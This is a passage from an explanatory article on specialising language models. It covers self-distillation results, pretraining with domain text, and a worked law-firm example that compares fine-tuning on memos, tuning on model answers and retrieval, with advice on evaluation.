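$$w_t = (1 - \alpha) + \alpha \frac{\ell_t}{\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the original model's penalty for that token and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average penalty over the reply. The teacher thus concentrates on what the original model didn't know. Another term penalises it for favoring words that the original model considers very unlikely. A second copy, the student, then writes its own answers to the training questions. At each token, it trains toward the teacher's probabilities for what should come next.

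The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, with the score in the field first and the general score second.

| Training | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 / 57.8 | 63.2 / 58.1 | 69.4 / 59.3 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 61.5 / 50.4 | 75.8 / 51.7 | 82.0 / 53.5 |
| Self-specialised teacher | 59.5 / 55.2 | 74.2 / 56.7 | 80.1 / 58.4 |

The method scored about 2 points lower in each field but regained about 5 points of general ability, using 1.7 times as much computation. The untrained model's general score varies by 1.5 points between the columns, though it should be the same model on the same tests, so small differences mean little.

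Surprisingly, this method gives extra weight to the same unlikely tokens that Lin and colleagues give less weight. The two approaches may be compatible, because in this method only the teacher trains directly on those tokens. However, the general tests were all multiple choice, so they could have missed losses in written answers, which Joshi and colleagues found to be the largest.

### Domain text from the start

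In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that specialising a finished general model is the cheapest approach. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a single domain. Each domain had only 300 million tokens of text, so at 5% the model saw the same text about 33 times. They then trained the models further on the domain text alone, which is domain adaptation without instruction tuning.

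The early exposure lowered the final loss on unseen domain text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 2.0% for written music. An ordinary model would have needed up to 1.75 times as much pretraining to match these gains. On proofs, the smaller model beat one with 3 billion parameters that had not seen the domain text in pretraining. The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge in the last stage, since they had less left to learn. Mixing general text into that stage helped ordinary models but did not close the gap.

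Baek and colleagues estimate that the smaller model has to process about a trillion tokens before the savings from running it cover the extra cost of training. The approach also needs a fairly large corpus. With 30 million tokens of domain text, it was better to add the text only in the last tenth of pretraining. With 3 million tokens, even this late addition led to severe overfitting, because the model saw each document more than 60 times.

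### A law firm with memos and model answers

Suppose a law firm has five million words of internal memos, or roughly 7 million tokens, and 2,000 example answers that its lawyers wrote to typical requests. That is too little data for the firm to benefit from pretraining its own model. In the closest of the earlier experiments, Hitachi had nearly three times as much text and six times as many example answers, but its model was still weak on difficult questions.

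If the firm trains a base model on the memos alone, it will get a good drafting tool for people who know how to start a memo, but the model won't reliably follow requests. A few passes over the text should be enough to teach it the memos' voice, since 80,000 tokens were enough to imitate a novelist. The model will probably also learn positions that the firm repeats in hundreds of memos, such as its usual advice on liability caps. It is unlikely to learn the conclusion of a single memo well enough to answer questions about it.

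Starting from an instruction-tuned model would preserve more of its ability to follow instructions. Llama 3 lost 6 of its 35 points on IFEval after training on 100 million tokens of news, and the firm has much less text, so the loss may be modest at a low learning rate. The more serious side effect is that a model trained on memos could put one client's details into another client's letter, just as the Austen model reused her characters' names. The firm should test whether it can extract names, sums and deal terms from the model before anyone uses it.

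Training an instruction-tuned model on the 2,000 answers alone would be cheaper and probably produce the better assistant. The model would learn how the firm's lawyers structure advice, how long their answers are, and when they ask for more information. It would keep most of its ability to follow instructions if the firm uses a low learning rate and the requests are varied. But it would learn few of the facts in the memos. If the answers cite internal precedents the model has never seen, the training may also teach it to invent such precedents. The firm should therefore include questions the model can't answer and count how often it says so. It should also check whether every reply now follows the same pattern, even when the user asks for a one-line answer.

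Using both makes sense if the firm wants the model to know its recurring positions as well as answer in its voice. The firm could train a base model on the memos mixed with general text, add the difference between the matching assistant's weights and the original base model's, and then tune on the 2,000 answers. The weight difference supplies general instruction following and refusals, which 2,000 legal answers would teach only in part. Rewriting the memos in several forms, or generating questions from them, should make more of their facts usable. The resulting model should recall facts better than one tuned on the answers alone, and match the firm's voice at least as well. However, the firm also takes on the risks of both kinds of data, including disclosure, and more stages where something can go wrong.

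None of the experiments compares these three options on a corpus this small, so the firm has to make the comparison itself. Before training, it should set aside 200 of the answers and all the memos from some of its matters. It can then run the same tests on the original model and each trained version:

| What to check | Test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask about repeated positions and about single memos, in wording that appears in neither dataset |
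| Voice | Have lawyers compare the model's answers with the 200 held-out ones, without knowing which is which |
| Obedience | Set limits that someone can check, such as a length, a reader or a clause to leave out |
| Side effects | Test general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, then try requests that have nothing to do with law |

The general tests can be short. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings using three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, as they did using their full set of nine categories. This held for the bar exam as well.

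### Supplying the memos when the model answers

The firm could also leave the memos out of training and use retrieval, in which software searches the memos for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval is the better choice for most of what the memos contain, because a lawyer usually needs the exact conclusion of a particular memo and a way to check it. In the earlier experiment on films, Llama-2 did far better with the article in its prompt than from memory, whatever the training order.

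Retrieval also suits information that changes or that only some people are allowed to see. If a court overturns a rule, the firm can remove the old memo the same day, whereas a trained model may keep repeating the old rule. The search software can also leave out memos that a lawyer isn't allowed to read. There is no comparable way to restrict access within a single model trained on all the memos.

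Retrieval works less well when the software can't find the right passage or when the answer depends on a pattern across hundreds of memos. At Hitachi, letting the original model look up passages did not make its answers more useful. Retrieval also gives a model little of the firm's voice, which the model can learn from the 2,000 answers.

The firm can therefore combine retrieval with instruction tuning. For each example answer, it would put the relevant memos in the request and train the model only on the answer. Because the answer would depend on text in the request, the training would give the model practice in using the memos and be less likely to teach it to invent their contents.
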